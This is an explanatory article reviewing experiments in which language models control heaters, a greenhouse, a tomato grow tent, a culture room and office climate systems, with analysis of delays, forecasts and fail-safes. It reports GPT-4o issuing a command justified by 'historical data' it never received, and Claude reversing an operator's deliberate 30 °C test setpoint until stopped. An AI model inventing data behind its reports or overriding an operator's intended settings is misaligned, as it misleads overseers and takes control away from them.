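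GPT-3.5 controlled the real heaters. The researchers also built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the equipment, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models on it. Each decision passed through a longer checking loop than in the first study:

1. An action agent proposes the two powers and forecasts both temperatures 30 seconds ahead.
2. A temperature validator checks whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the setpoint. If not, one agent makes a new forecast, a second revises the power of heater 1, and a third revises heater 2 to suit.
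3. Once the proposal passes, a power validator checks that both values are between 0 and 0.3 W. If they aren't, another agent revises them.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the software sends the best available proposal to the heaters.

Some of the prompts contradict themselves. The action agent's prompt gives the heater's range as 0 to 1 W in one line and limits it to 0.3 W in another. The power validator's goal mentions a limit of 30. The agent that revises heater 1 has instructions both to return a power value and to "provide only boolean response" (true or false). On the real equipment, GPT-3.5's proposals went through the power revision 20 times. A line of code capping the power at 0.3 W would have enforced the limit without calling a model.

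### Checking while the temperature changes

Decisions took an average of 34.2 seconds on the real heaters and 12.5 seconds on the digital twin. The slowest decision on the real heaters took 72.7 seconds. Each command was meant to run for 30 seconds, so the average decision on the real heaters took longer than that, and during the slowest one the old command ran for more than twice its planned time.

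Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the longer times to the checking. For example, if the heaters are running at high power and the average temperature is a little below the setpoint, the action agent might propose to keep heating. While the validator examines this proposal, the heaters keep running on the old command, and the temperature passes the setpoint. The next agent then receives a warmer reading along with a proposal that made sense for the old one. It sends the proposal back for revision, which takes more time, and by then the temperature has changed again.

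The number of revisions supports this explanation. GPT-3.5's proposals needed 59 revisions on the real heaters (39 for temperature and 20 for power), compared with 19 on the twin. But the paper doesn't report decision times for each model, so faster models may explain part of the twin's lower average. The network connection or OpenAI's servers may also have been slower on some days.

More rounds of checking also don't guarantee a new answer. In a planning puzzle from the same paper, which involved no physical equipment, models had to find a valid route through a diagram. The software prompted them to avoid routes they had already tried, but most retries produced the same routes again.

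The kit's dead time makes the temperature check even harder. Because a new command takes about 16 seconds to affect the reading, roughly the first half of each 30-second window shows the effect of the previous command. The constants in the prompts describe heat capacity and heat loss but not dead time. A proposal that brings the reading to the setpoint after 30 seconds can overshoot because some of the heat has not yet affected the reading.

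On the digital twin, the researchers paused the simulation while the agents worked, so every check used the same temperature and no old command kept running in the background. They write that this allowed repeatable experiments "without compromising control fidelity". The runs were repeatable, but pausing also removed the delay that had caused the trouble on the real heaters. The slowest decision on the twin took 93 seconds and did no damage, but the same wait on the real equipment would have kept the old power settings running for three planning periods.

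The twin therefore tests whether a model chooses sensible heater powers when it has unlimited time. A test of the whole control loop should keep the simulation running under the old command until the agents answer.

### A forecast without heat loss

The models also made poor forecasts. In an example that Vyas and Mercangöz tabulate, the model's forecast was 0.09 °C too high after three seconds and 3.31 °C too high after 30. Between those times, the correct solution rose by 0.53 °C and the forecast rose by 3.74 °C, about seven times as much.

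The constants in the prompt show what went wrong. Each heater has a mass of 4 grams and a heat capacity of 500 joules per kilogram and kelvin, so warming it by 1 K takes 2 joules. The forecast rises by about 0.14 K per second. That is exactly what about 0.28 W of heating would do if no heat escaped:

0.28 W / 2 J per K = 0.14 K per second

But at 306 K (33 °C) in a 20 °C room, the same constants give a heat loss of about 0.24 W through moving air and radiation. That leaves only about 0.04 W, which warms the heater by 0.02 K per second and matches the correct solution. The model's formula would be right for a heater that loses no heat, but the prompt instructions required it to include both kinds of loss.

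The paper also criticises the model for calculating the whole 30 seconds in one step, even though the heat loss changes as the heater warms. This matters much less, because a single 30-second step that included the losses would have been wrong by only about 0.1 K.

A model that predicts seven times too much warming tends to set too little power when the heaters are cold. It can correct the shortfall after the next reading, but each correction on the real equipment took half a minute or more. The forecasts also affect the checking loop, because the agents that revise the powers start from them.

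The digital twin could have produced a correct forecast almost instantly. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* gave its two best models a simulator for forecasting, and their control became smoother.

In another example, the model gave both heaters 0.25 W without considering their temperatures, and the hotter one overheated. The paper classifies this as a reasoning failure, but the goal in the prompt also contributed because it specified only the average temperature. The average can be exactly at the setpoint while one heater is far too hot and the other far too cold. A temperature limit for each heater would have ruled this out.

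### How close to a PID controller?

The abstract of the second study describes the language model's performance as similar to that of a PID controller. The time-weighted mean absolute errors, in which errors above and below the setpoint don't cancel, show how accurate this description is.

| Controller | Mean error, real heaters | Mean error, digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
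| GPT-4o | not run | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | not run | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | not run | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | not run | 2.12 |

On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's mean error was 35% larger than the PID controller's, but its root-mean-square error, which gives large deviations more weight, was only 11% larger. That is arguably similar performance for a small laboratory heater. On the twin, both of GPT-3.5's errors were about three times as large as the PID controller's, even though the simulation waited for its answers, and that difference is too large to call the performance similar.

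The language model's delay counts on the real heaters, yet it compares better with the PID controller there than on the twin, mainly because the PID controller did much worse on the real equipment. According to the paper, the real heaters had changing room conditions, varying starting temperatures and poor reproducibility. Such disturbances add error to both controllers and make the relative gap look smaller. The twin has fewer of them, so it shows more clearly how well each controller chooses its commands.

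The comparison also depends on the PID controller's tuning, and the paper doesn't report its settings. Oliveira and Hedengren had biomedical engineering undergraduates tune a PID controller for this kit in three two-hour classes, with the controller acting once a second.

GPT-4o made smoother adjustments than GPT-3.5 but had a larger error and needed more temperature revisions, 32 compared with 19. The Llama models needed only three and two revisions but controlled the temperature worst, so passing the validator's check more often did not mean better control. One possible reason is that the validator only checks whether the average temperature would move closer to the setpoint. A proposal that moves it from 3 K away to 2.9 K away passes, although more power would have been better.

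The abstract also says that removing the re-asking loop revealed its "critical role", but the paper reports no run without the loop. Its data therefore can't show whether the extra checks improved the commands enough to make up for the delay they caused. The authors' conclusion is more modest than the abstract, in that they still consider PID control the best choice where delay matters and see language models mainly in supervisory or advisory roles.

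### Later studies

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on real heaters with 2026 models. Current models would probably make far fewer mistakes with a two-threshold rule, so the old accuracy figures are of little use for judging them. The delay problem could be smaller with a fast model or larger with one that reasons at length before answering, and finding out would require a new run on the hardware.

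In the closest follow-up, from July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested language models on a simulated room. A decision took 3.84 seconds on average with their small trained model, 4.50 with GPT-4o and 6.28 with DeepSeek-V3, including any re-asking. The small model was the fastest even though it needed the most re-asks, about 38 per 100 decisions. The simulation advances only after it receives a valid command, so slow decisions can't affect the room's temperature. Wang and colleagues call for tests on hardware and for measurements of the slowest answers as well as the average.

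Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, handle disagreements between agents differently in a system that ventilates a dairy barn. Each agent controls one quantity and acts every five minutes. When the agents' commands conflict, fixed priority rules decide between them without another round of model calls. The agents run on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on a single consumer graphics card. Nogueira and Skogestad also tested a version in which a Claude model coordinates the agents, but at a slower level of the system.

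## A small greenhouse run by GPT-4o

Slow answers from a language model matter less when the equipment it controls also responds slowly. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a miniature greenhouse that warms by roughly 0.3 °C per minute at full heat, or about 0.1 °C during a 20-second wait. Some versions of this controller still oscillated. In another case, GPT-4o based a command to the greenhouse on data it had never received.

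### The greenhouse and the prompt

The greenhouse is an acrylic box of 50 by 50 by 60 cm with a live plant inside as a natural source of variation. The controller sets the duty cycle (the share of full power delivered) of a 100 W ceramic heater from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and can turn the ventilation fan on or off. The fan replaces the air in the box with room air, which cools the greenhouse when the room is cooler. The task was to follow a target temperature that changed during the run.

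At each step, the software sent GPT-4o a prompt with the target, the current temperature and the room temperature. The instructions were to choose a heater duty cycle and a fan setting, with emphasis on matching the target temperature "exactly". GPT-4o returned both settings with a short explanation.

GPT-4o's prompt didn't include the previous command, earlier temperatures, or a switching rule like the one in the oven experiment. A single reading of 27 °C didn't show whether the greenhouse was warming or cooling, or whether the heater was still hot from the last command.

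The word "exactly" probably made things worse, because the thermometer is only accurate to within 0.5 °C. When it reads 0.3 °C below the target, the actual temperature may be correct, but nothing in the prompt suggests ignoring the difference.

### Past runs and predictors

Rasheed and colleagues tested GPT-4o alone, with a database of past runs, and with a predictor that forecast the effect of a command before GPT-4o chose one. They tried three predictors: a linear formula, a neural network that uses the last ten readings and commands (an LSTM), and a hybrid that corrects a simple heat equation with a small neural network. The training data came from 15 recordings of the greenhouse, about 53 hours in total.

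| Version | Heater and fan use | Tracking error | When asked to use the fan less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | few heater levels, little fan | outside the top three | little change |
| With database | heater mostly near off or full | among the two lowest | little change |
| With LSTM | many heater levels | among the two lowest | less fan, worse tracking when the target fell |
| With linear or hybrid predictor | many heater levels | middle | less fan, worse tracking when the target fell |

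GPT-4o working alone had the third-lowest error when the prompt asked for less fan use. It is hard to see why that request would improve tracking, so small differences in this ranking may mean little. A companion paper states that the thermometer's uncertainty makes it difficult to call any controller superior.

The database held runs by a conventional controller that uses model predictive control (MPC). This controller forecasts the temperature with a mathematical model, calculates the best sequence of commands, applies the first one and then starts again with a new reading. The companion paper, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), describes how the controller behaved when it had to economise on heating and ventilation. It rarely used the heater, but when it did, it usually ran it at full power.

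Both database examples in the GPT-4o paper come from a run of this economising controller, so GPT-4o plausibly copied its preference for turning the heater fully on or fully off from those records. The researchers observe that this version tends to repeat past choices, but they don't trace the extreme heater settings to the MPC controller.

The records also lacked the target temperatures, because GPT-4o's query fetched only the past temperatures, heater settings and fan settings. One row shows full heat at 27.3 °C, but the MPC controller could have been heating towards 30 °C at the time, so the row doesn't show how to hold 27.3 °C. GPT-4o still made a sensible choice in the example. To raise the temperature from 27.1 to 27.34 °C, it chose a duty cycle of about 0.3, reasoning that the higher settings in the records went with larger temperature rises.

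### A misread forecast

In two other examples, the greenhouse was at 27 °C, the room at 23 °C and the target at 30 °C. GPT-4o used a predictor to test four heater settings with the fan off. Each forecast covered ten steps, or about ten minutes if the steps were one minute long, as in the training data.

| Heater setting | LSTM forecast | Hybrid forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.80 °C | 27.60 °C |
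| 0.5 | 28.43 °C | 28.43 °C |
| 0.8 | 28.93 °C | 28.83 °C |
| 1 | 30.08 °C | 28.97 °C |
| GPT-4o's choice | 0.8 | 1 |

With the LSTM, GPT-4o chose 0.8, mistakenly claiming that this setting came closest to 30 °C. The forecast for 0.8 was more than a degree below the target, while the forecast for full power missed it by only 0.08 °C. GPT-4o also argued that full power could cause overshoot, which is a better reason, since the greenhouse might still be warming quickly after ten minutes. Rasheed and colleagues present the choice as the best available and don't mention the misreading.

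A short program would avoid this mistake by running the predictor on all 42 combinations of the heater's 21 settings and the fan's two, then picking the best. GPT-4o tried four of them. A language model might still be useful for turning an operator's wishes into a scoring rule for such a program.

### Why the temperature may have oscillated

Some versions with a predictor kept oscillating once they were close to the target. The paper doesn't explain this, but the forecasts suggest possible causes.

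The LSTM forecasts that a greenhouse at 27 °C would lose only 0.2 °C in ten minutes with the heater off and gain 1.4 °C at 50% power, the smallest nonzero setting that GPT-4o tested. Interpolating between these forecasts gives about 6% of full power to hold 27 °C. If GPT-4o tests equally coarse settings near the target, it has to alternate between too much heat and none. The heater can be set much more finely, so this limit cycle would come from GPT-4o's choice of settings to test.

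The hybrid predictor could also lead GPT-4o to cool the greenhouse too far. It forecast that a greenhouse at 27 °C in a 23 °C room would warm by 0.6 °C with the heater off. That can happen for a while if the heater is still hot, but this predictor doesn't receive past commands, so it can't take the heater's recent use into account. If GPT-4o relies on such a forecast when the greenhouse is slightly too warm, the fan will seem like the only way to cool it. The fan may then cool it so much that the heater has to come back on.

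Stored heat probably contributes too. The box holds about 180 grams of air, which a 100 W heater could warm by 33 °C per minute if all the heat went into the air. The warming that the LSTM forecasts at full power is about a hundred times slower. Most of the heat must therefore go into the heater, the roughly 16 kg of plastic walls, the plant and the room. GPT-4o couldn't allow for heat still stored in the heater, because the prompt left out the previous command.

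There is also evidence that the language model was not the only cause. The temperature oscillated under the MPC controller too when heating and ventilation carried no penalty, and the controller switched the heater and fan frequently. Neither its scoring rule nor GPT-4o's prompt penalized switching.

### Asking for less fan use

The researchers then changed the prompt so that "minimal usage of the fan" came first and matching the target came second. GPT-4o had already rarely used the fan when working alone or with the database, so little changed in those versions. With a predictor, it used the fan clearly less than before, but the temperature strayed further from the target while the target was falling.

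The fan was the main means of cooling. With the fan off, the greenhouse could lose heat only through its walls. At the rate in the LSTM forecast, cooling from 27 to 26 °C would take about 50 minutes. GPT-4o followed its instructions here. The poor tracking came from the order of priorities in the prompt and the slow heat loss through the walls.

An operator who wants to save the fan but still cares about cooling would do better to state a limit, such as using the fan only when the greenhouse is more than 1 °C too warm. "Minimal usage" leaves GPT-4o to decide how much error is acceptable. It also refers to running time, not switching. A fan that runs for one minute in every ten has low usage but switches 12 times an hour.

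Rasheed and colleagues regard the result as a success for control by prompt, since a change of wording reliably reduced fan use without anyone rewriting a cost function. That is fair for the fan. But the MPC controller, unlike the prompt, sets the trade-off with an explicit number. It penalizes one step at full heat as much as a temperature error of 0.32 °C, and an engineer can adjust that penalty and predict the direction of the effect.

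### Comparison with conventional and learned controllers

In the companion paper, GPT-4o was tested against the MPC controller and a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The MPC controller had the lowest mean tracking error, and the learned controller's was slightly higher. The error of the GPT-4o versions varied widely, depending on their tools and prompts.

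When heating and ventilation were free, the best GPT-4o version behaved much like the MPC controller but used the heater and fan more. The learned controller left the fan on almost all the time and heated continuously to offset the cooling. This produced the smoothest temperature curve but wasted the most energy.

With a penalty on heating and ventilation, all three controllers used them less. GPT-4o ran the fan intermittently and varied the heater setting more than the others did, with no significant loss of accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about the other two. According to its text, the MPC controller did about as well as before and the learned controller did noticeably worse, but according to the caption for the same results, the MPC controller struggled and the learned one followed the target closely.

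The stronger argument for GPT-4o is that it takes little effort to set up. The learned controller needed 100,000 one-minute training steps in simulation, equivalent to 69 days, and further training on the real greenhouse did not improve it. MPC requires a good mathematical model and some expertise in optimisation. Rasheed and colleagues note that GPT-4o needs no training and little specialist knowledge.

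This is true of GPT-4o on its own, but the two versions with the lowest errors depended on the work that using GPT-4o was supposed to save. One copied from an MPC controller that somebody had already built and run, and the other used a neural network trained on recordings of this greenhouse.

### A command without data

In the failed case, the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C, the room at 22.6 °C and the target at 31 °C. The prompt told GPT-4o to use the database of the earlier MPC run as a guide, which takes two queries. The first looked up when the run started and ended, and returned a period of about six hours on 1 March 2025. The second, which should have fetched the temperatures and commands from that period, never ran. Rasheed and colleagues couldn't explain why.

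GPT-4o still answered, setting the heater to 0.75 and turning the fan on, and cited "historical data" as its reason. The researchers call this a hallucination and describe the command as arbitrary, though similar to what GPT-4o had done shortly before. If GPT-4o repeated a recent command, the software must have kept part of the earlier exchange, because the prompt contained no previous command.

The missing data would have helped. The successful example used the same database and the same six hours, and one of its rows is for exactly 28.4 °C, with the heater at 0.79 and the fan off. GPT-4o's invented heater setting was close to the real one, which makes the answer look credible, but its fan setting was the opposite.

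Running the fan was a serious mistake because the greenhouse needed to warm by 2.6 °C. At its rated airflow, the fan would remove about 132 W of heat at that temperature, while the heater at 0.75 supplies 75 W, so the greenhouse would cool. The real fan may well be weaker than its rating, because the learned controller ran it almost constantly and still followed its target. In that case the greenhouse might have warmed a little, but more slowly than with the fan off.

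Software can detect a missing answer and, for example, hold the last good command for a minute or hand over to a simple thermostat. The temperature in this greenhouse changes very little in one minute. An invented command gives the software no sign that anything is wrong. Both values were within the permitted range, so a format check like the oven's would have passed them. If the database had stayed unavailable for an hour, GPT-4o could have gone on inventing commands every minute, each with a reassuring explanation. A missing answer is safer than an invented command only if someone has programmed a fallback.

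The written explanation was misleading, and the query log revealed the failure by showing that no data had come back. Rasheed and colleagues argue that written explanations make this kind of control easier to audit, and that a quick look at the record exposes the failure. But few operators would compare the explanation with the log for each of the 360 decisions in a six-hour run.

The researchers suggest that the controller should not act unless the database has returned at least one row. The software that runs the queries can enforce this rule by counting the rows, without relying on GPT-4o. The rule would have stopped this command, but it would not have prevented GPT-4o from misreading the forecast, because in that case the data arrived and GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from it.

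Du and Chan describe a stricter arrangement, in which a digital twin tests every proposed command and returns a counterexample to the model if the command would do harm. The greenhouse already had predictors that could have served this purpose, but in the experiment they were only tools that GPT-4o could consult, not a required check on its commands to the heater.

A more recent greenhouse design gives the model no direct control of the heater. In *AgriSense* (2026), which exists only in simulation, the model makes structured proposals, a separate layer validates them, and conventional PI or PID controllers carry them out (a PI controller is a PID controller without the rate-of-change term). If a model in such a system invented a target temperature, the greenhouse could still become too warm or too cold, but the conventional controller would keep setting the heater power based on the actual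 temperature.

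## A grow tent and a culture room run by Claude

Hardware failed in two home projects that gave Anthropic's Claude, a newer model, different roles. In Boise, Idaho, the web developer Martin DeVido let Claude control every device in a grow tent containing a tomato plant. In London, the builder of a small room for tissue cultures (plants grown from tiny cuttings in sterile jelly) used a short program to switch the devices and had Claude review the program's work.

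### A tomato plant for 100 days

DeVido's run lasted from 24 November 2025 to 4 March 2026, according to *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, a website that retells the project from his posts and press reports. Every 15 to 30 minutes, Claude read the air temperature, humidity, CO2, soil moisture and the difference between air and leaf temperature, and looked at the plant through a camera. It then decided which of six devices to run: a grow light, a heat mat, two fans, a water pump and a humidifier. *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, a blog post by the software developer Dries Buytaert, shows a typical decision, in which Claude compared two soil probes and gave the plant 200 ml of water. None of the accounts mentions a thermostat or timer as a lower level of control.

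At that pace Claude woke between 4,800 and 9,600 times, far too often for a model to reread everything it had seen and done. In *CLAUDE + SOL*, a retrospective he posted as @d33v33d0, DeVido explains that he wrote his own loop in Python and gave Claude a "sleep" tool. At the end of each round, Claude uses the tool to set its next wake-up time and record what it observed and did. The software keeps this summary and deletes the rest. According to the website, Claude also had a periodic two-hour sleep to condense its memory further.

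The sleep tool lets the controller choose how long to sleep. During a two-hour sleep, the last commands run unattended for four to eight times as long as usual. The summaries record only what Claude believes it did, so the software still has to report the real state of every device at each wake-up.

### The crash in December

Some weeks into the run, every device turned off. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the programme entry for a talk by DeVido, calls this the "Day-30 crash", but the website puts it on day 34. Ground News' *A Single Ai Facing a Plant* (2026), which summarises an article in the French outlet Numerama, gives 6 January as day 43. That agrees with a start on 24 November and puts day 30 on 24 December and day 34 on 28 December. Vedhathiri's *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support* had reported the failure by day 38, which fits either date.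 The day-30 figure may come from DeVido himself, but it could also be rounded.

The website says the failure came from a recursion error in the Arduino microcontroller, meaning that code kept calling itself until it ran out of memory. An Arduino crash would explain why the devices shut off, but not why Claude went offline, which the website also reports. DeVido wrote his loop in Python, where "RecursionError" is a standard error message, so the fault may have been in the loop instead.

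At the end of the project, about ten weeks after the crash, Claude wrote a thread using only its summaries. It said that the plant had survived "14 hours of darkness" and that Claude had 13 minutes to save it. These figures are compatible if the system was down for 14 hours and the rescue took 13 minutes once Claude was back. Claude would normally have made 28 to 56 decisions in 14 hours.

When Claude came back online, it found the plant wilting, turned on the light, heat mat and fan, and gave emergency water. HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* credits the AI with detecting the failure and quickly restoring the equipment, but that can only be true of the last few minutes, because a model that is offline can't restart itself.

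Something or someone else must have done that, but none of the accounts identifies what or who. The programme entry mentions a "guardian daemon", a background program for recovery, without explaining what it watches or whether it was already running in December. Such programs usually act within seconds or minutes, so the 14-hour outage suggests that DeVido added it afterwards, that it failed, or that a person restarted the system.

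### Was "all off" a safe state?

Darkness was probably the plant's smallest problem, since a late-December night in Boise lasts about 15 hours. Plants also lose less water in the dark, so the wilting suggests that the soil was dry or cold. The plant was getting roughly 1,200 ml of water a day at that stage, so it would have missed about 700 ml in 14 hours without the pump.

Whether off is the safe position depends on the device and on how long the failure lasts.

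| Device | Off for many hours | On for many hours |
|---|---|---|
| Grow light | a longer night | heats the tent |
| Heat mat | cold roots take up less water | may overheat the roots |
| Exhaust fan | traps heat if the light or mat is on | cools and dries the tent |
| Circulation fan | still, damp air around the leaves | little harm |
| Water pump | the soil dries out | floods the pot |
| Humidifier | the air dries out | encourages mould |

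Having everything off was a good choice for the first few hours. It rules out flooding and overheating, and the exhaust fan isn't needed when nothing produces heat. After a day or two, it would kill the plant, which depends on the equipment for water and light.

The tent therefore needed a second fallback for longer outages. Whenever Claude had been silent for an hour, an ordinary timer could have run the light and pumped 200 ml every four hours, for the usual total of 1,200 ml a day.

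Luck may also explain why everything switched off. An Arduino normally releases its relays when it restarts, but one that freezes holds them in their last position. A freeze during watering could have left the pump running.

### One decision every half hour

Claude could change each device in the tent only once per wake-up, apart from the pump, which starts and stops for each dose. The other relays therefore could not switch more than about four times an hour, which is too slow to count as chatter. The wake-up interval alone set this limit, so it would have held even if Claude had chosen each device's state at random.

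A slower oscillation was still possible. Claude could run the exhaust fan because the air was damp, find the air too dry half an hour later and start the humidifier, and keep alternating all day. DeVido showed Claude's decisions on a live web page, but there seems to be no published switching record showing whether this happened.

The long interval leaves each command running unchecked until the next wake-up. A lamp can warm the air in a small closed tent by several degrees in half an hour, while soil takes hours to dry and fruit takes weeks to ripen. At the last reading on day 100, the air was at 28.5 °C, half a degree below the top of the website's range for tomatoes. If Claude had turned off the exhaust fan then, the air might have been too warm for half an hour, which a tomato can easily survive.

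Watering leaves much less room for error. A pump that delivers a litre a minute would put 30 litres into the tent before Claude could stop it at its next decision half an hour later, so the equipment has to end each dose by itself.

### One plant and no comparison

The plant produced six to eight ripe tomatoes. This is good evidence that Claude can keep a tomato plant alive in a well-equipped tent, but not that it does so better than a timer and a thermostat, because DeVido grew no second plant under conventional control. "Zero human intervention" also needs a narrow reading, because the plant used about 120 litres of water between days 30 and 100, and somebody had to refill the tank unless the pump drew from the mains.

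The press reports mostly repeat DeVido's account and are imprecise about details. Vedhathiri reports that the plant had 15 to 20 new leaves by day 38, but in a note from a few days later, included in Buytaert's post, Claude counted six to eight leaves in view. DeVido also has money at stake. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* reports that he funds the work with proceeds from a fan-created meme coin with a market value of $1 million.

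Failed plant-care projects get less attention than successful ones. Hackaday's *Comparing 'AI' For Basic Plant Care With Human Brown Thumbs* covers a houseplant project in which Google's Gemma 3, a smaller open model, ran a grow light and a pump. According to the copy of the article on Poliverso, the model failed badly and kept the light on when it should have been off.

In a post that OKX carries, DeVido has since announced a study with four tents and promised to publish every sensor reading. One tent gets no extra CO2 and serves as the control, but an AI runs it too, so the study can't show what the AI contributes.

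### A thermostat between Claude and the radiator

The London builder started with the same idea as DeVido. TC Lab Blog's *The Plan* (2026) describes about £434 of equipment in one room, with Claude as "lab director". According to the blog's *The Research Pivot*, Claude was to act as the thermostat, turning a radiator on below 20 °C and off above 24 °C.

By 9 March 2026 the builder had decided against this. Claude ran only every 15 minutes, and *Closing the Loop* argues that the room could be too warm for 14 minutes before Claude noticed. So a program reads the temperature every 30 seconds and uses a smart plug to turn the radiator on below 22.6 °C and off above 23.0 °C. Claude reviews the program's log and can edit the thresholds.

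The builder's data can be used to check this argument. According to TC Lab Blog's *The Shelly Problem* (2026), the radiator ran for about 15 minutes while the room warmed from 22.5 to 23.1 °C, then stayed off for about 15 minutes while it cooled again, a rate of 0.04 °C per minute in each direction. If Claude had used the same thresholds and checked just before the temperature crossed one, the temperature would have moved about 0.6 °C past it before the next check, keeping the room between 21.9 and 23.7 °C. The cultures need 20 to 25 °C, so Claude would have been fast enough for ordinary days.

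The post also reports 27 relay actions in the first full day. A 30-minute cycle would have produced more, even with the radiator out of action for ten hours, so the usual cycle was probably longer and the extra overshoot even smaller.

As with the laboratory heaters, a delay does less harm when the radiator uses less power. The smart plug had been overheating at 2,000 W, so the builder turned the radiator down to 1,250 W. TC Lab Blog's *The Humidity Problem* (2026) reports that the radiator then ran for 35 to 45 minutes at a time and stayed off for 15 to 20. The warming and cooling rates now add up to about 0.05 °C per minute instead of 0.08. This drop is nearly proportional to the drop in power, as the simple heat balance for a room predicts.

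A better reason for the coded thermostat is that Claude may not answer. TC Lab Blog's *Remote Access and First Data Analysis* (2026) describes a day when the builder left the radiator on. The room stayed above 28 °C for five hours and reached 32.3 °C. If Claude controlled the radiator, the room could overheat again if the internet connection failed while the radiator was on.

Running Claude every 30 seconds wasn't an option either. In TC Lab Blog's *The Agent Goes Autonomous* (2026), each review takes about 30 seconds and costs 12 cents on average, so reviews at that rate would cost about $350 a day.

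### Six rules for turning the heater off

The builder reasoned that cultures survive a cold room but not an overheated one. The thermostat therefore turns the radiator off if:

- it can't reach the sensor software
- the latest reading is more than five minutes old
- it can't reach the smart plug
- it can't read its settings file
- the thermostat program crashes
- the operating system tells the program to stop

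The rule about the plug can't work as written, because a program can't turn off a plug it can't reach. All six rules also depend on the small computer that runs the thermostat. If that computer freezes or loses power while the radiator is on, the plug stays on. A plug that turns itself off unless it receives a new command every few minutes would handle both failures.

Off seems to be the right fail-safe state for the radiator in this room. On 10 March a housemate switched the radiator off at its own switch, and the temperature fell to 20.1 °C over about ten hours, still just warm enough for cultures. The flat's central heating gives the room a second source of heat, which the tomato tent apparently lacked. The room had no cultures yet, so nobody has tested the choice on living tissue.

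### A reading from the afternoon

The rule about old readings proved useful within minutes of the thermostat's first start, at 23:40 on 9 March. The latest reading was 18.1 °C, but it was nearly seven hours old (24,605 seconds) because a loose wire had stopped the sensor from reporting that afternoon, so the program kept the radiator off. A separate thermometer in view of the room's camera showed 20.8 °C.

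The old reading and the correct one, 20.8 °C, were both below the lower threshold, so either would have turned on the radiator. The builder writes that the old reading would have done so needlessly, but the radiator also turned on once the builder had pushed the wire back in and the sensor reported 20.5 °C. The old reading was dangerous because it was stuck at 18.1 °C. It would never have reached the upper threshold of 23.0 °C, so the thermostat would never have turned the radiator off. At the rate measured the next day, the room would have passed that threshold in about an hour and kept warming through the night.

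In its log entry, Claude called the program's behaviour correct. Claude was reviewing the thermostat, whose log already labelled the reading as stale, so the two systems did not reach the same conclusion independently, although the builder counts them as having done so.

### What Claude's reviews caught and missed

On the day the housemate switched off the radiator, the thermostat kept commanding heat for ten hours while the room got colder. None of the six rules applied, since the readings were fresh and the plug responded. A reviewer that reads the log every 15 minutes should be good at spotting this, and Claude had about 40 chances. In its summary of the day, however, Claude mentioned warnings only for humidity and described the fall in temperature as a "diurnal pattern" (the normal difference between day and night). It may have raised no alarm because the temperature never left the permitted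 range. The builder worked out the cause from the log and later started recording the plug's power draw, which drops to zero when the radiator's own switch is off.

Claude also missed an error in its data. Before the thermostat existed, a database bug caused a request for the last hour's readings to return everything since midnight. Claude received 497 readings instead of about 120 and analysed them as one hour's trend. The builder noticed the mismatch.

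In an emergency, Claude could in principle stop the thermostat by writing "enabled: false" in the settings file. When the builder tried this from a script to let the overheated plug cool down, the thermostat turned the radiator back on within seconds. The builder concluded that one has to stop the program itself.

The reviews did catch a high setpoint. In TC Lab Blog's *Why Plants Grow in the Dark* (2026), the builder set the thermostat to 30 °C to show on a graph that the radiator warms the room. Within a minute Claude classified the setting as dangerous and changed it back, and the builder had to stop Claude to finish the test. The quick response was lucky, because reviews run every 15 minutes and the average wait is more than seven minutes. The thermostat had accepted 30 °C, and none of the six rules would have stopped Claude from writing that number by mistake.

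## Heating and cooling in offices

The London builder put a coded thermostat between Claude and the radiator. Office buildings have long had several layers of control like this between the person who picks a temperature and the motor that opens a valve. A language model in an office usually works in one of the upper layers, choosing setpoints or operating modes at intervals of a few minutes to two hours.

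### The layers of control in a building

Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, describe a common type of office system. A central unit mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, cools the mixture and blows it through ducts. Each zone (a room or part of a floor) has a damper, a flap that controls how much of this air the zone receives.

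In the lowest layer, PI controllers move the dampers and valves, for example by opening a zone's damper further when the zone is too warm. In the layer above, reset rules slowly adjust settings that all zones share, such as the air pressure in the ducts. A damper more than 95% open suggests that its zone is short of air, so the rule counts it as a request for more pressure. Every two minutes, the rule either raises the pressure setpoint by 12 pascals per request or, if the system has capacity to spare, lowers it by 12. At that pace, it takes at least 42 minutes to go from the starting value of 500 pascals to the minimum of 250. The slow pace gives the PI controllers time to settle before the setting changes again. In the top layer, people or schedules choose the room temperatures.

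A language model has plenty of time to respond in the upper layers. In *ThermoLLM*, the simulated five-zone office from the first section, the model takes about four seconds of each 15-minute interval to answer.

This arrangement doesn't fully protect the equipment, because the conventional controller reacts to every new setpoint. If a model raises a setpoint by 2 °C and lowers it again 15 minutes later, the controller may start a compressor and then stop it, unless a minimum run time prevents this. The model's setpoint changes cause the needless start, even though the controller is working correctly.

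### A winter trial in Yokohama

Song and colleagues introduced the idea of letting a language model run a building's heating and cooling in 2023, when they tried it with GPT-4 in simulation. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) tested it in a real office in Yokohama, a single 322-square-metre room with seven air-conditioning units and about 19 people on an average day.

In a preliminary test, the researchers gave GPT-4 a scoring formula from the earlier work and asked it to cool four imaginary rooms to 22 °C. It chose more cooling for a room at 19 °C than for one at 23 °C, and it ranked the rooms consistently in only about 30% of the trials. The researchers therefore added more context to the prompt, including the office workers' ratings of their comfort, estimates of each unit's power use and a record of earlier settings and their results.

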